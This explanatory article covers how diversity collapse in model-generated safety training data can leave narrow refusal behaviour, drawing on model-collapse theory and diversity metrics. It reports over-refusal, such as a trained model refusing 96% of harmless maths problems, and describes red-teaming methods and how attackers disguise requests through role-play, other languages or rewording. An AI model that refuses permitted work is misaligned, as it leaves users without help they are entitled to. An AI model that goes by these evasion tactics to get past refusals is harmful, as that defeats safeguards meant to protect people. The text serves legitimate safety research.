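# Diversity Collapse in Safety Training Data Generated from Small Seed Sets

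## What does it mean to bootstrap safety training data from a few seeds?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquires its abilities by predicting text from a very large corpus. The corpus includes fraud, malware and abuse, so after this training the model will help with those too. Developers correct for this by training it further on harmful requests paired with the replies they want, mostly refusals. That takes thousands of harmful requests, and developers often have a model write them, a process called *bootstrapping*. They give the model a *seed set*, which may be a few hundred example requests or only a list of topics or rules, and ask it to write more requests of the same kind. Often they feed the new examples back in as further seeds.

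The worry is *diversity collapse*, a loss of variety in the generated data. If the generated requests stay close to the seeds, a model trained on them may refuse anything that resembles the seeds but comply with other kinds of harmful requests.

In a hypothetical example, a school gives its pupils a homework assistant and does not want it to forge letters from parents. A teacher writes one seed: "Write a note from my mother so that I can skip the swimming lesson." The same process applies to the far more serious harms that developers worry about.

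### Refusal training and guard models

*Refusal training* means teaching a model to decline harmful requests, by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies both the request and the reply, and training adjusts the model until that reply becomes probable. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

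$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i; \theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j; \theta)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ its refusal, $x_b$ is a harmless request and $y_a$ a helpful answer, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The penalty $\ell$ is large when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusals count relative to helpful answers. In the school example, $x_h$ is the forged-note request, and $x_b$ might be a real mother's request for help with a letter about her daughter's cold.

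In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reply to each request instead of learning from a target reply. A rule or a second model scores the reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The model generates new replies throughout training, but the requests usually come from a set prepared beforehand, so a narrow set of requests is a problem here too.

A *guard model* is a separate classifier that labels a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on one such classifier, stresses that developers can update and recalibrate a guard without changing the assistant. Many guards are also trained on generated data, so the same worry applies to them. But evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other, because a guard may fail to flag a request that the assistant behind it would have refused.

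Guard models also help produce refusal data. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, let the model write its own refusal, and keep only the replies that a guard model classes as safe. They then fine-tune the same model on those replies. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on an NVIDIA model, describes a similar last step, in which a content-moderation classifier filters out unsafe responses.

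### The Self-Instruct loop

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known bootstrapping recipe, a loop for teaching GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, to follow instructions of every sort without paying people to write tens of thousands of them. The recipe was not designed for safety training.

1. The pool starts with 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote by hand. At each step the program draws eight instructions from it, six of them human-written and two that the model produced earlier.
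2. The eight go into a prompt as examples, and the model writes new instructions. Further prompts make it write an input (where the task needs one) and an output for each.
3. A filter compares every new instruction with those already in the pool. It uses ROUGE-L, a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. Only an instruction that stays below 0.7 against every existing one gets through. Simple rules throw out other failures, such as instructions that are too long or that mention images.
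4. The survivors join the pool, and the program draws again.

The run produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every seed, and 82,439 worked instances of them. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-3 gained 33 percentage points on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks. An expert who reviewed a sample of 200 instructions judged that 92% described a valid task, but that the instruction, input and output were all valid in only 54% of cases.

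A ROUGE-L threshold forces some variety of wording but not of purpose, as the school's seed shows. Suppose the model proposes the same sentence with "maths" in place of "swimming". The two sentences share 13 of 14 words in order, which gives a score of 0.93, so the filter drops the new one. Now suppose the model proposes "Draft a letter signed as my mum to get me out of gym." The overlap is two words and the score is about 0.15, so this sentence enters the pool, although it is a request for the same forgery.

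Wang and colleagues included the two generated examples in each prompt to promote diversity, and they report that many of the new instructions overlapped little with their nearest seed. They measured this overlap with ROUGE-L too, so the result has the same blind spot. They also found that human ratings of the trained model rose with the amount of generated data but almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. Repetition in the later data would explain this slowdown, but so would the model having already learned to follow instructions by then.

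Self-Instruct lists as a limitation that its method might show "brittleness with respect to uncommon and creative instructions", because language models do best on what is common in their training text. This matters more for safety than for tasks like homework help, because people who try to get around a refusal write such instructions on purpose.

### From instructions to harmful requests

A new product has no real attacks to collect yet, so developers have to pay people to invent them. Anthropic did this on a large scale and released 38,961 attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). (*Red teaming* is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave.) The work is unpleasant, because people spend hours coaxing abuse out of a chatbot, and it starts again whenever the developer changes the rules. What people write may also lack variety. Wang and colleagues complain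 that people asked for instructions mostly supply popular tasks, and Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, say that hand-written tests are few and alike partly because annotators are expensive.

Perez and colleagues had Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, write questions for a chatbot built on Gopher, and used a classifier to mark which of the chatbot's replies were offensive. Gopher first generated half a million questions from a one-line prompt with no examples. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies and could serve as seeds. The researchers then put five earlier questions at a time into the prompt, favouring those that had drawn the most offensive replies, and asked for more. The success rate rose and the diversity of the questions stayed about the same, so a round of bootstrapping does not have to reduce diversity.

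Reinforcement learning did narrow the questions. Rewarding the question-writing model for offensive replies, with only a light penalty for drifting from its starting point, led to more than 40% of its questions drawing such replies, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The model kept generating versions of one effective question, "What would you do if you were invisible?" With a heavier penalty, its questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries.

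Those questions were used for testing, but *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used model-written attacks for training. People wrote 42,496 attack prompts, and a model shown a few examples wrote another 140,335. A model trained for helpfulness but not harmlessness answered each prompt, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Each revision used a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, the "constitution". The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, this model wrote pairs of answers, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a principle. Those choices trained a preference model that supplied the reward. This stage added 491,142 model-written attack prompts, which brought the share written by people down to about 6%.

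*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs even less human writing. The researchers used the Self-Instruct loop with its 175 seeds and added 20 prompts for kinds of question that a model is likely to get wrong. The model generated topics for each kind, then instructions for each topic. Prompted with 16 principles and five worked examples, it responded to all the instructions, explaining its refusal where it judged a request harmful. The researchers then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The process required fewer than 300 lines of human writing. The added question types quoted in the paper concern gaps in a model's knowledge (future events, legal expertise) more than harm, so the harmful requests in such a dataset are largely those the loop happens to generate.

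Commercial developers now use similar methods. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that people wrote seed prompts for the Chinese model of that name, covering common risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model then disguised these prompts, for example as role-play or academic discussion, and a judge model recorded which versions got past the target model. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) describes PolicyAlign, a method that generates instructions that would violate a written policy, without starting from example requests.

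### What can narrow

A dataset can have several kinds of variety, with plenty of one and hardly any of another. An *attack tactic* is a general way of disguising or framing a harmful request, separate from the request's topic.

| What can narrow | In the school's seed | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | a forged letter from a parent | a changed mark on a school report |
| Attack tactic | none, the pupil asks outright | a play in which a character reads such a letter aloud |
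| Wording | one tidy sentence | a misspelt half-sentence, or a page of pleading |
| Context | a single message in English to a chatbot | the same wish in Polish, or late in a long chat, or put to an assistant that can send email |

The most common complaint is about wording. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that freely generated prompts from these methods tend to be "lexically clean and stylistically uniform", unlike what real users type. The range of prompt lengths can also narrow. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) sampled a target length for each prompt because a generator otherwise tends to write short ones.

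Seeds seldom mention context, such as the language of a request, so it is easy to overlook. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) used GPT-5 to generate 6,000 user requests covering a wide range of harmful intents. The instruction specified English, so the requests cover only one language, however well they cover topics.

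The refusals can lose variety too. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained for too long on AI feedback began to use the same comforting phrases in most of its replies to attacks. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) avoids a single stock refusal by drawing each one at random from 20 templates, but all of them are short sentences like "I can't assist with that." The form of the refusal also affects how often a model answers harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusals that only state the refusal with training on refusals that only give the reason for it. After training on 1,024 safety examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 24% of a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts when the examples only stated the refusal, and 71% when they only gave the reason. It complied with 3% or fewer of the harmful requests in AdvBench either way.

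Filtering the refusals can also remove requests. López-Ávila and colleagues studied political manipulation using a method similar to that of Lee and colleagues. With one attempt per prompt, the guard accepted no refusal for 8,009 prompts (19.88%), which the standard procedure would have dropped without notice. These may well be the hardest cases, the ones the model most needed to train on. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79.

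Finally, harmless examples teach the model when not to refuse. If every letter to the school in the training data is a forgery, the assistant may turn away a mother who needs a note because her daughter has a cold. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called *over-refusal*. Xue and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on harmful requests with refusals, mixed with about 22,000 general-purpose harmless instructions, and it refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. When they replaced the 22,000 instructions with 248 harmless requests, made by removing the harmful part from harmful ones, refusals of the mathematics problems fell to 1%. However, the *attack success rate* (here the share of harmful prompts whose reply contained no stock refusal phrase) was 8% instead of 1% on one test set. The 248 examples reduced over-refusal more because they resembled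 the harmful requests more closely than the general-purpose instructions did.

### Three links

Bootstrapping weakens a model's refusals only if the seeds limit the generated data, those limits carry over into what the model refuses, and people send harmful requests that fall outside them. Any of these conditions can fail. The generator may produce requests to change marks even though no seed mentions them. The assistant may refuse to change a mark because it learned the idea of forgery from the examples about notes. It's also possible that no pupil ever asks it to change one.

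There is some direct evidence that generated attacks are less varied than their seeds. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), an automated attacker disguised a set of plain harmful requests, and the overlap in wording within the set rose from 0.19 to 0.43. Part of that rise comes from the disguises, which reuse the same framing and vocabulary, so the figures do not show that the range of topics shrank. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) note in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* that many generation methods get their diversity simply by starting from a large seed set, which a developer with a few dozen seeds cannot do. Repeated training on model output can reduce variety further by wiping out rare cases (*model collapse*), but a generator can favour a few typical outputs even without it.

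Narrow safety training data may teach a model to refuse only a narrow range of requests. Havrilla and colleagues conclude from work on language models in general that diverse training data is essential for performance on unfamiliar inputs. Refusal, however, can spread beyond the training examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this to similarity. Each update on a harmful request also raises the probability of refusal for requests the model represents as similar, and partway through training that probability reached about 10% even for ordinary prompts. Xue and colleagues measured how far the effect reaches by paraphrasing the harmless remainders of their training requests more and more loosely. A model trained with $\alpha = 0.2$ refused 71% of the remainders and 45% of the loosest paraphrases, compared with 4% and 2% before training. The effect therefore extends beyond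 the training examples but weakens with distance. Because all these test requests were harmless, the experiment doesn't show how often the model would refuse harmful requests at the same distance.

Attackers are more likely than ordinary users to send requests that fall outside the data. A dataset that covers the common cases is enough for most ordinary users, who aren't trying to get around the training. An attacker who is refused can change the topic, the language, the length of the conversation or how the request is disguised, and needs only one version to work.

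## Why would a model's own output lose variety?

Generated prompts can lose variety by chance, through filtering, through the generator's own training, or because the generator copies the examples in its prompt. Most of the loss from chance builds up over many rounds of training on model output. The other three can narrow a dataset in a single round, and developers often generate safety data only once.

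### Chance losses over repeated rounds

Suppose the school's teacher has 200 forgery requests, and two of them (1%) ask for a play in which a character reads the forged letter aloud. A model trained on the 200 learns their proportions perfectly and writes 200 new requests, and the teacher throws the old ones away. Each new request has a 99% chance of not using the play, so the chance that none of them uses it is

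$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

If a batch contains no example of the tactic, the next model has none to learn from, and resampling alone cannot bring it back. An item with share $p$ is missing from a batch of $M$ with probability $(1-p)^M$, a formula that *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies to words in a body of text. The process is not biased against rare items, so the tactic's expected share stays at 1% from one round to the next, but its actual share drifts at random and can reach zero.

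Biologists call this genetic drift. In their standard model, each generation of a fixed-size population copies its genes at random from the previous generation, and eventually only one variant remains. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares this to language models, with words in place of gene variants.

Drift also reduces variety as a whole, at a rate that is easy to work out. Let $H$ be the chance that two prompts picked at random from a set of $n$ differ in tactic, where the same prompt may come up twice. In the next round's set, the two picks land on the same prompt with probability $1/n$, and then they cannot differ. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the old set, which differ with probability $H$. So

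$$\mathbb{E}[H_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) H_t$$

With 200 prompts, variety is expected to fall by half a percent per round and to halve after about 138 rounds. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, uses the same calculation for a population that takes 1.38 million generations to lose half its genetic variation.

The average doesn't show how likely a rare tactic is to disappear. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives bounds on how soon an item is lost. For the play, the formula gives a chance of loss of at most 54% after five rounds and 71% after ten, and with numbers this small the true values lie close to those limits. Over the same ten rounds, $H$ falls by only 5%. Suresh and colleagues stress that forgetting is slow, because the time it takes grows roughly in proportion to how often the item occurred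 in the original data. A word that occurs a million times on the web would therefore last a long time, but a tactic with two examples in a seed set could disappear within a few rounds.

Much of the theory uses a bell curve instead of a list of tactics. Take any feature of a prompt that has a number, such as its length, and suppose it follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Each round fits a normal distribution to $n$ samples and draws $n$ new ones from the fit. If the fit uses the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, which divides by $n$, then

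$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t$$

which is the same factor as before. Statisticians often divide by $n-1$ to remove this bias, and then the expected variance does not shrink at all. Yet Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The two facts are compatible because the changes multiply. A quantity that goes up by half or down by half with equal chance keeps the same average, but one rise and one fall leave it at 75% of where it began. A few runs with very large variance hold up the average while almost every run shrinks. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run for this reason, since a developer trains one sequence of models and never sees the average.

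Shumailov and colleagues describe model collapse in two stages: models first lose the rare cases, then converge on something that barely resembles the original data, often with much less variance. To test this on text, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model generated a continuation of every passage, the next model was trained on those continuations, and so on. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text that it would never have produced. Their error on real articles rose and then levelled off, at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's according to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). The damage was minor when each round kept a random 10% of the original data. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations,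 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of chance.

### Keeping the original data

These losses depend heavily on throwing the old data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing the data in each round with adding the new data to the old. In a simple regression model, the test error grows with every round under replacement but soon levels off under accumulation. The bell curve behaves in a similar way. If each round adds $n$ samples and keeps all earlier ones, including the real data, the expected variance settles at a fraction

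$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

of where it started. For $n = 200$ that is 99%, and even for $n = 10$ it is 84%. Partial replacement helps too. In the model that Riis analyses, replacing half of the data each round means that an unlucky batch halves the play's share instead of wiping it out.

Schaeffer and colleagues build on such results to argue that fears of model collapse are exaggerated. They found eight definitions of the term in 28 earlier papers, including any increase in error, unlimited growth in error, vanishing variance, and the loss of rare cases. Researchers using different definitions have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, but a later team, which defined collapse as unlimited growth in error, cited it as evidence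 that accumulation prevents collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long total collapse would take under full replacement. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution (a measure of its variety). They estimate that with web-scale data, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. That estimate is for pretraining, and a small pool would collapse much sooner. With 200 prompts spread evenly over ten tactics, total collapse takes a few hundred rounds, and individual tactics disappear long before that. Even for pretraining, Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare cases to be lost, though they say it is unclear how many or how quickly.

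The Self-Instruct loop keeps its human-written seeds and does not retrain the generator between rounds, so it avoids the worst of this process. However, the seeds preserve only the tactics they contain, and they become a tiny part of the final dataset. By the end of the run that Wang and colleagues describe, each of the 175 seeds is one example in about 52,600, unless the generator has made more like it. Test error and variance can both look good while such an example has almost no influence on training.

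In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) studied what happens to rare cases in training loops that mix some fresh real data into every round. Each training set holds 128 points, and a run fails if, after six rounds, the model produces the most typical members of a rare group at less than half their original rate. The number of rare points in each new training set follows an exact probability law, so the researchers only had to measure how a model responds to a given number of rare points, which takes single training runs instead of long chains. They could then calculate the risk of failure over six rounds.

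In one test the rare group made up 5% of the real data, and each training set included 40 fresh real points. When the researchers added random noise to all the model's output before retraining, the forecast failure rate was 25.6% and the actual rate was 26.4%. When they concentrated the same amount of noise on a quarter of the outputs, the forecast was 50.2% and the actual rate was 52.4%. The average forecast error was below 6 percentage points for nine of the ten kinds of generative model tested. It was above 16 points for the tenth, whose output kept drifting in a way that was not visible in single training runs.

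The same researchers found that counting examples by category can hide losses within a category. In a test on small pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. By analogy, a safety dataset might keep its quota of "fraud" prompts while the ordinary kinds of fraud drop out, though the researchers did not train any models on text.

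Adding fresh data does not always restore the original distribution either. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) proved that a common type of image generator, when repeatedly retrained with a fixed share of fresh data, settles on a smoothed version of the real distribution, with the greatest loss in fine structure. This result does not carry over to language models because it depends on a detail of how those image generators sample.

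### Filters with an incomplete reference

Developers rarely keep everything that a model generates. A filter can remove garbled or irrelevant text, but it needs a standard for good data, and if that standard is too narrow, the filter will also remove good but unfamiliar data.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, proved that filtering new samples can undo the protection that comes from accumulating data. They start from the bell-curve model in which every round adds to the old data, but they add only a fixed fraction of the new samples, those that score best against a target $u^*$. This target represents the filter's limited standard for good data. Over the rounds, the mean of the data moves to $u^*$ and the variance goes to zero, even though the real data stays in the pool. The decline follows a power law, so it is steep at first and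 then slow. After $t$ rounds, the variance is at most of the order of $t^{-\psi}$, for some positive $\psi$.

The proof assumes normally distributed data and a filter with a single target, so Qiao and colleagues also ran simulations with other distributions, including ones with several clusters or heavy tails. The table gives the data's spread after 200 rounds relative to its initial spread, as a range over four distributions and three sample sizes.

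| | No filter | Filter with a local target |
|---|---|---|
| Old data kept | 0.95 to 1.04 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Old data replaced | 0.03 to 2.23 | 0.00 |

Increasing the sample size from 100 to 500 per round made replacement without a filter much safer in most cases, as the theory of drift predicts, but filtered data collapsed at every size. In a distribution with one small cluster, filtering also reduced that cluster's weight, from 0.24 to 0.16 when each round had 500 samples and the old data was kept.

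Qiao and colleagues' experiments with real images are less clear-cut. Ten parties each held a skewed selection of real images, and three standard filters used these as the reference for choosing which generated images to keep. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the images kept by each filter covered less of the real images' variety than a random choice did (0.35 to 0.47, against 0.48). The filters matched or beat random choice on a second set of photographs, and did much better than random choice on faces. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike that even a skewed reference is informative. Two methods that combined the parties' references beat random choice on all three sets.

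In a small test with text, the researchers also repeatedly fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta language model, on its own news summaries, keeping those that best matched a reference made up only of technology stories. On other topics, the resulting models did worse than models trained on a random selection, a difference that appeared early and persisted. The researchers present this as a narrow check of the mechanism, and it covers only one model and one reference topic.

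None of these experiments used safety data, so applying their results to refusal training is an inference. A developer with a small seed set may well use it to build the filter too, for instance by training a classifier on the seeds to decide whether a generated request is harmful. If all the school's seeds are forged notes, such a classifier could reject a request to change a mark on a report because it doesn't resemble any of them. The seeds would then limit the data's variety both when the model writes requests and when the filter chooses among them.

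Filtering can reduce variety much faster than drift. If a feature follows a bell curve and a filter keeps the half of the samples closest to the centre, 14% of the variance is left after one round. Drift alone, with 200 samples per round, would take almost 400 rounds to reduce the variance that much.

What a filter selects for matters as much as how strict it is. Self-Instruct's filter rejects text that is too similar to the old data, so the theorem does not apply to it. The Llama test used a score from the same ROUGE family to keep the most similar text. Riis reaches a compatible theoretical result using a simple model in which people and machines repeatedly publish text and learn from it. In this model, republishing whatever the machines write erases all structure beyond a short window of words, but selecting for quality, correctness or novelty can preserve deeper structure indefinitely.

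### What post-training does to the generator

A chatbot asked to name a lighthouse keeper will often suggest "Elias". This is an example of *mode collapse*, in which a generator's output concentrates on a few typical answers. It appears even without training on the model's own output. Developers usually generate safety data with models that have been through *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. There are several explanations for how this stage narrows the output.

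One is *typicality bias*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a systematic preference among human raters for familiar text over unusual text. A model trained to please them learns the preference along with everything else. A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically maximises a reward $r(y)$ for each reply $y$, minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible solution is

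$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that all replies are equally good, but that the raters' taste for the familiar adds $\varepsilon \log \pi_0(y)$ to the reward. Then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\varepsilon/\beta}$$

If $\varepsilon = \beta$, the exponent is 2. A generator that originally wrote 90% plain requests and 10% requests written as plays would write 98.8% and 1.2%, even though no rater thought the plays were worse.

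The way text is sampled from the model can have the same effect. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that common decoding methods favour probable text, so even a perfect model of the data would produce too much common text. Sampling at a *temperature* of 0.5, for example, squares the probabilities and rescales them, as in the calculation above. If this bias shrinks the spread of the output by 10% per round, a model repeatedly trained on its own output keeps about 35% of the original spread after ten rounds, and drawing more samples does not prevent this loss.

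Raising the temperature often cannot restore the lost variety, because the narrowing goes too far. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to pick at random from equally likely options. More than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases the top option's score exceeded the next by over 14 nats, which makes it more than a million times as probable. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. The paper traces the problem to post-training by comparing the models with versions that had not been through it. The same models could state the correct probabilities when asked, so they still contained the information about the alternatives.

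Researchers disagree about which part of post-training is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that attributes the loss to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In that work, fine-tuning on example replies preserved diversity, but the preference stage reduced it. After the preference stage, all of a model's answers meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test. *Sample What You Say* (2026), by contrast, summarises the random-choice experiments as showing that the collapse gets worse at every stage of post-training. Both could be right, since answering factual questions and picking at random are very different tasks, and inventing harmful requests is different from both.

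Preference training is not the only possible cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites researchers who traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The narrow training set explains the narrow output without any reference to raters' tastes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds mode collapse in small models fitted to an artificial language, where the researchers knew the true probabilities and no rater was involved. They split the excess concentration into three parts: random variation between fits, systematic error, and how far that error favours what is already common. The first two always push towards collapse. The third can push the other way, but in some conditions the models collapsed in spite of it.

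Whatever the cause, this loss of variety plausibly carries over into bootstrapped data. If a developer asks such a model a thousand times for a harmful request, the output will lean towards the kinds it produces most readily, repeated many times, even if the seeds are varied and the filter is perfect.

### Copying the examples in the prompt

Bootstrapping prompts usually contain examples, and a language model continues a text in the way that best fits what came before. After eight plainly worded requests, the best fit for a ninth is another plainly worded request. This mechanism is separate from drift and mode collapse because it does not change the model's parameters. Uniform examples keep the output close to the seeds, but varied examples can move it away from what the model would usually produce.

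If 1% of the pool uses a rare tactic and each prompt shows eight examples drawn at random, about 8% of prompts include that tactic. With the other 92%, the tactic appears in the output only if the model produces it without an example.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every new request copies the tactic of one example drawn at random from the whole pool, and nothing is ever removed. A tactic with one seed among 175 can never disappear, and its expected share stays at 1 in 175. But each copy makes further copies more likely, so as the pool grows, the tactic's share settles at a level that depends mostly on chance in the early draws. In about 39% of runs, that level is less than half of the original share. A tactic that no seed uses never enters the pool.

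Real generators lose less variety than this because they also draw on what they learned in training. Self-Instruct takes six of the eight examples in each prompt from the human-written seeds, which limits the effect of chance in the early outputs. Perez and colleagues' questions also kept their diversity when earlier questions served as examples, so copying doesn't necessarily narrow a dataset much.

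### Data generated only once

Much safety data comes from a single pass, in which a model writes the requests, a filter removes some, and the developer trains on the rest. Drift can't build up in a single pass. The sample can still miss a rare tactic by chance, but this is less likely in a larger sample. If a tactic appears in 1% of the prompts a model writes, the chance of missing it is 13% in a sample of 200 prompts and about two in a billion in a sample of 2,000.

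Mode collapse, copying and filtering all operate at full strength in a single pass, and their effects multiply. Suppose a generator used the play in 10% of its requests before post-training. Squaring the probabilities, as in the calculation for typicality bias, reduces this to 1.2%. If the developer's filter then passes 90% of plain requests but only 30% of plays, because its reference contains none, the share falls to 0.4%. If the developer keeps 200 requests, there is a 44% chance that none of them uses the play. Without the squaring and the filter, that chance would be practically zero. These numbers are invented, but no step in the calculation involves training a model on its own output. Keeping 20,000 requests would bring in about 80 plays, but they would still make up only 0.4% of the data.

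## How is the diversity of a set of prompts measured?

A set of 20,000 generated requests is too large to read and sort by hand, so developers compute a diversity score. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides diversity into three components. *Variety* is the number of kinds in a dataset, *balance* is how evenly the items are spread across them, and *disparity* is how different the kinds are from each other. Suppose the school's data contains 100 requests to forge a note and 100 to alter a mark. If those counts changed to 199 and one, variety would stay the same but balance would get much worse. Scores differ in how they weight these components and in what they count as a difference, which could be wording, meaning or attack tactic.

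### Wording

The cheapest scores count repeated words. An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ words in a row, and n-gram diversity is the share of a dataset's n-grams that are unique. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) joins all the texts in a dataset $D$ into one and adds up the shares for runs of one to four words:

$$\text{NGD}(D) = \sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{\text{number of unique } n\text{-grams in } D}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } D}$$

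The maximum n-gram diversity score is 4. The school's seed and its copy with "maths" in place of "swimming" score 2.38 together. The seed and the reworded request for a letter to get out of gym score 3.93, so n-gram diversity and Self-Instruct's ROUGE-L filter both miss the similarity between prompts that are worded differently.

*Self-BLEU*, introduced in *Texygen* (2018), has the same weakness. BLEU is a score from machine translation that rises with the number of n-grams a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the dataset as the reference for each text $d$ and takes the average:

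$$\text{Self-BLEU}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \text{BLEU}(d,\; D \setminus \{d\})$$

A high self-BLEU score means the texts are repetitive. The score depends heavily on how long a run of words BLEU counts. For one model in *Texygen*, it was 0.92 with runs of up to two words and 0.41 with runs of up to five, so scores from different papers are often not comparable. According to the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), some researchers have also found self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse. It is also slow because it compares every text with every other. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* estimates that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

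The *compression ratio* is much faster. A program such as gzip shortens a file by storing repeated passages only once, so repetitive data shrinks more:

$$\text{CR}(D) = \frac{\text{size of } D}{\text{compressed size of } D}$$

Here a high value means repetitive text. Other researchers invert the fraction, so repetitive text gets a low value, as in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025).

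The table gives compression ratios from *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* for five sets of general instructions. People wrote three of them, and language models wrote most of the other two from small seed sets.

| Instruction set | Main writers | Ratio, full texts | Ratio, texts cut to control for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | people | 2.58 | 2.83 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | people | 2.68 | 2.46 |
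| Open Assistant | people | 2.89 | 2.37 |
| Alpaca | models | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| Unnatural Instructions | models | 4.19 | 6.04 |

The bootstrapped sets are the most repetitive in both columns. This is evidence about the first link, from seeds to generated data, but these are not safety datasets and the comparison covers only wording. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) reports a similar gap between human-written prompts and prompts a model wrote in the voices of invented people.

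The order of the three human-written sets reverses when the texts are cut, which shows how much length affects the measurement. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) explains that a longer text contains fewer new words per page because the writer draws on a limited vocabulary. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, a set of news articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, but the first three sentences of the same articles had a ratio of 2.37. When the researchers cut both sets to the same length, both ratios were 2.27.

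Adding prompts lowers measured n-gram diversity, much as making them longer does. A developer who compares 175 seeds with 50,000 generated requests will therefore find less n-gram diversity in the larger set, even if the generator varies its prompts as much as the seed writers did. Researchers usually correct for this by comparing equal numbers of prompts cut to equal length. With safety data, however, cutting a long prompt may remove the part that contains the harmful request.

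### Meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The most common diversity score is the mean distance over all pairs in a set of $n$ texts:

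$$\text{MPD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(u_i, u_j)\bigr)$$

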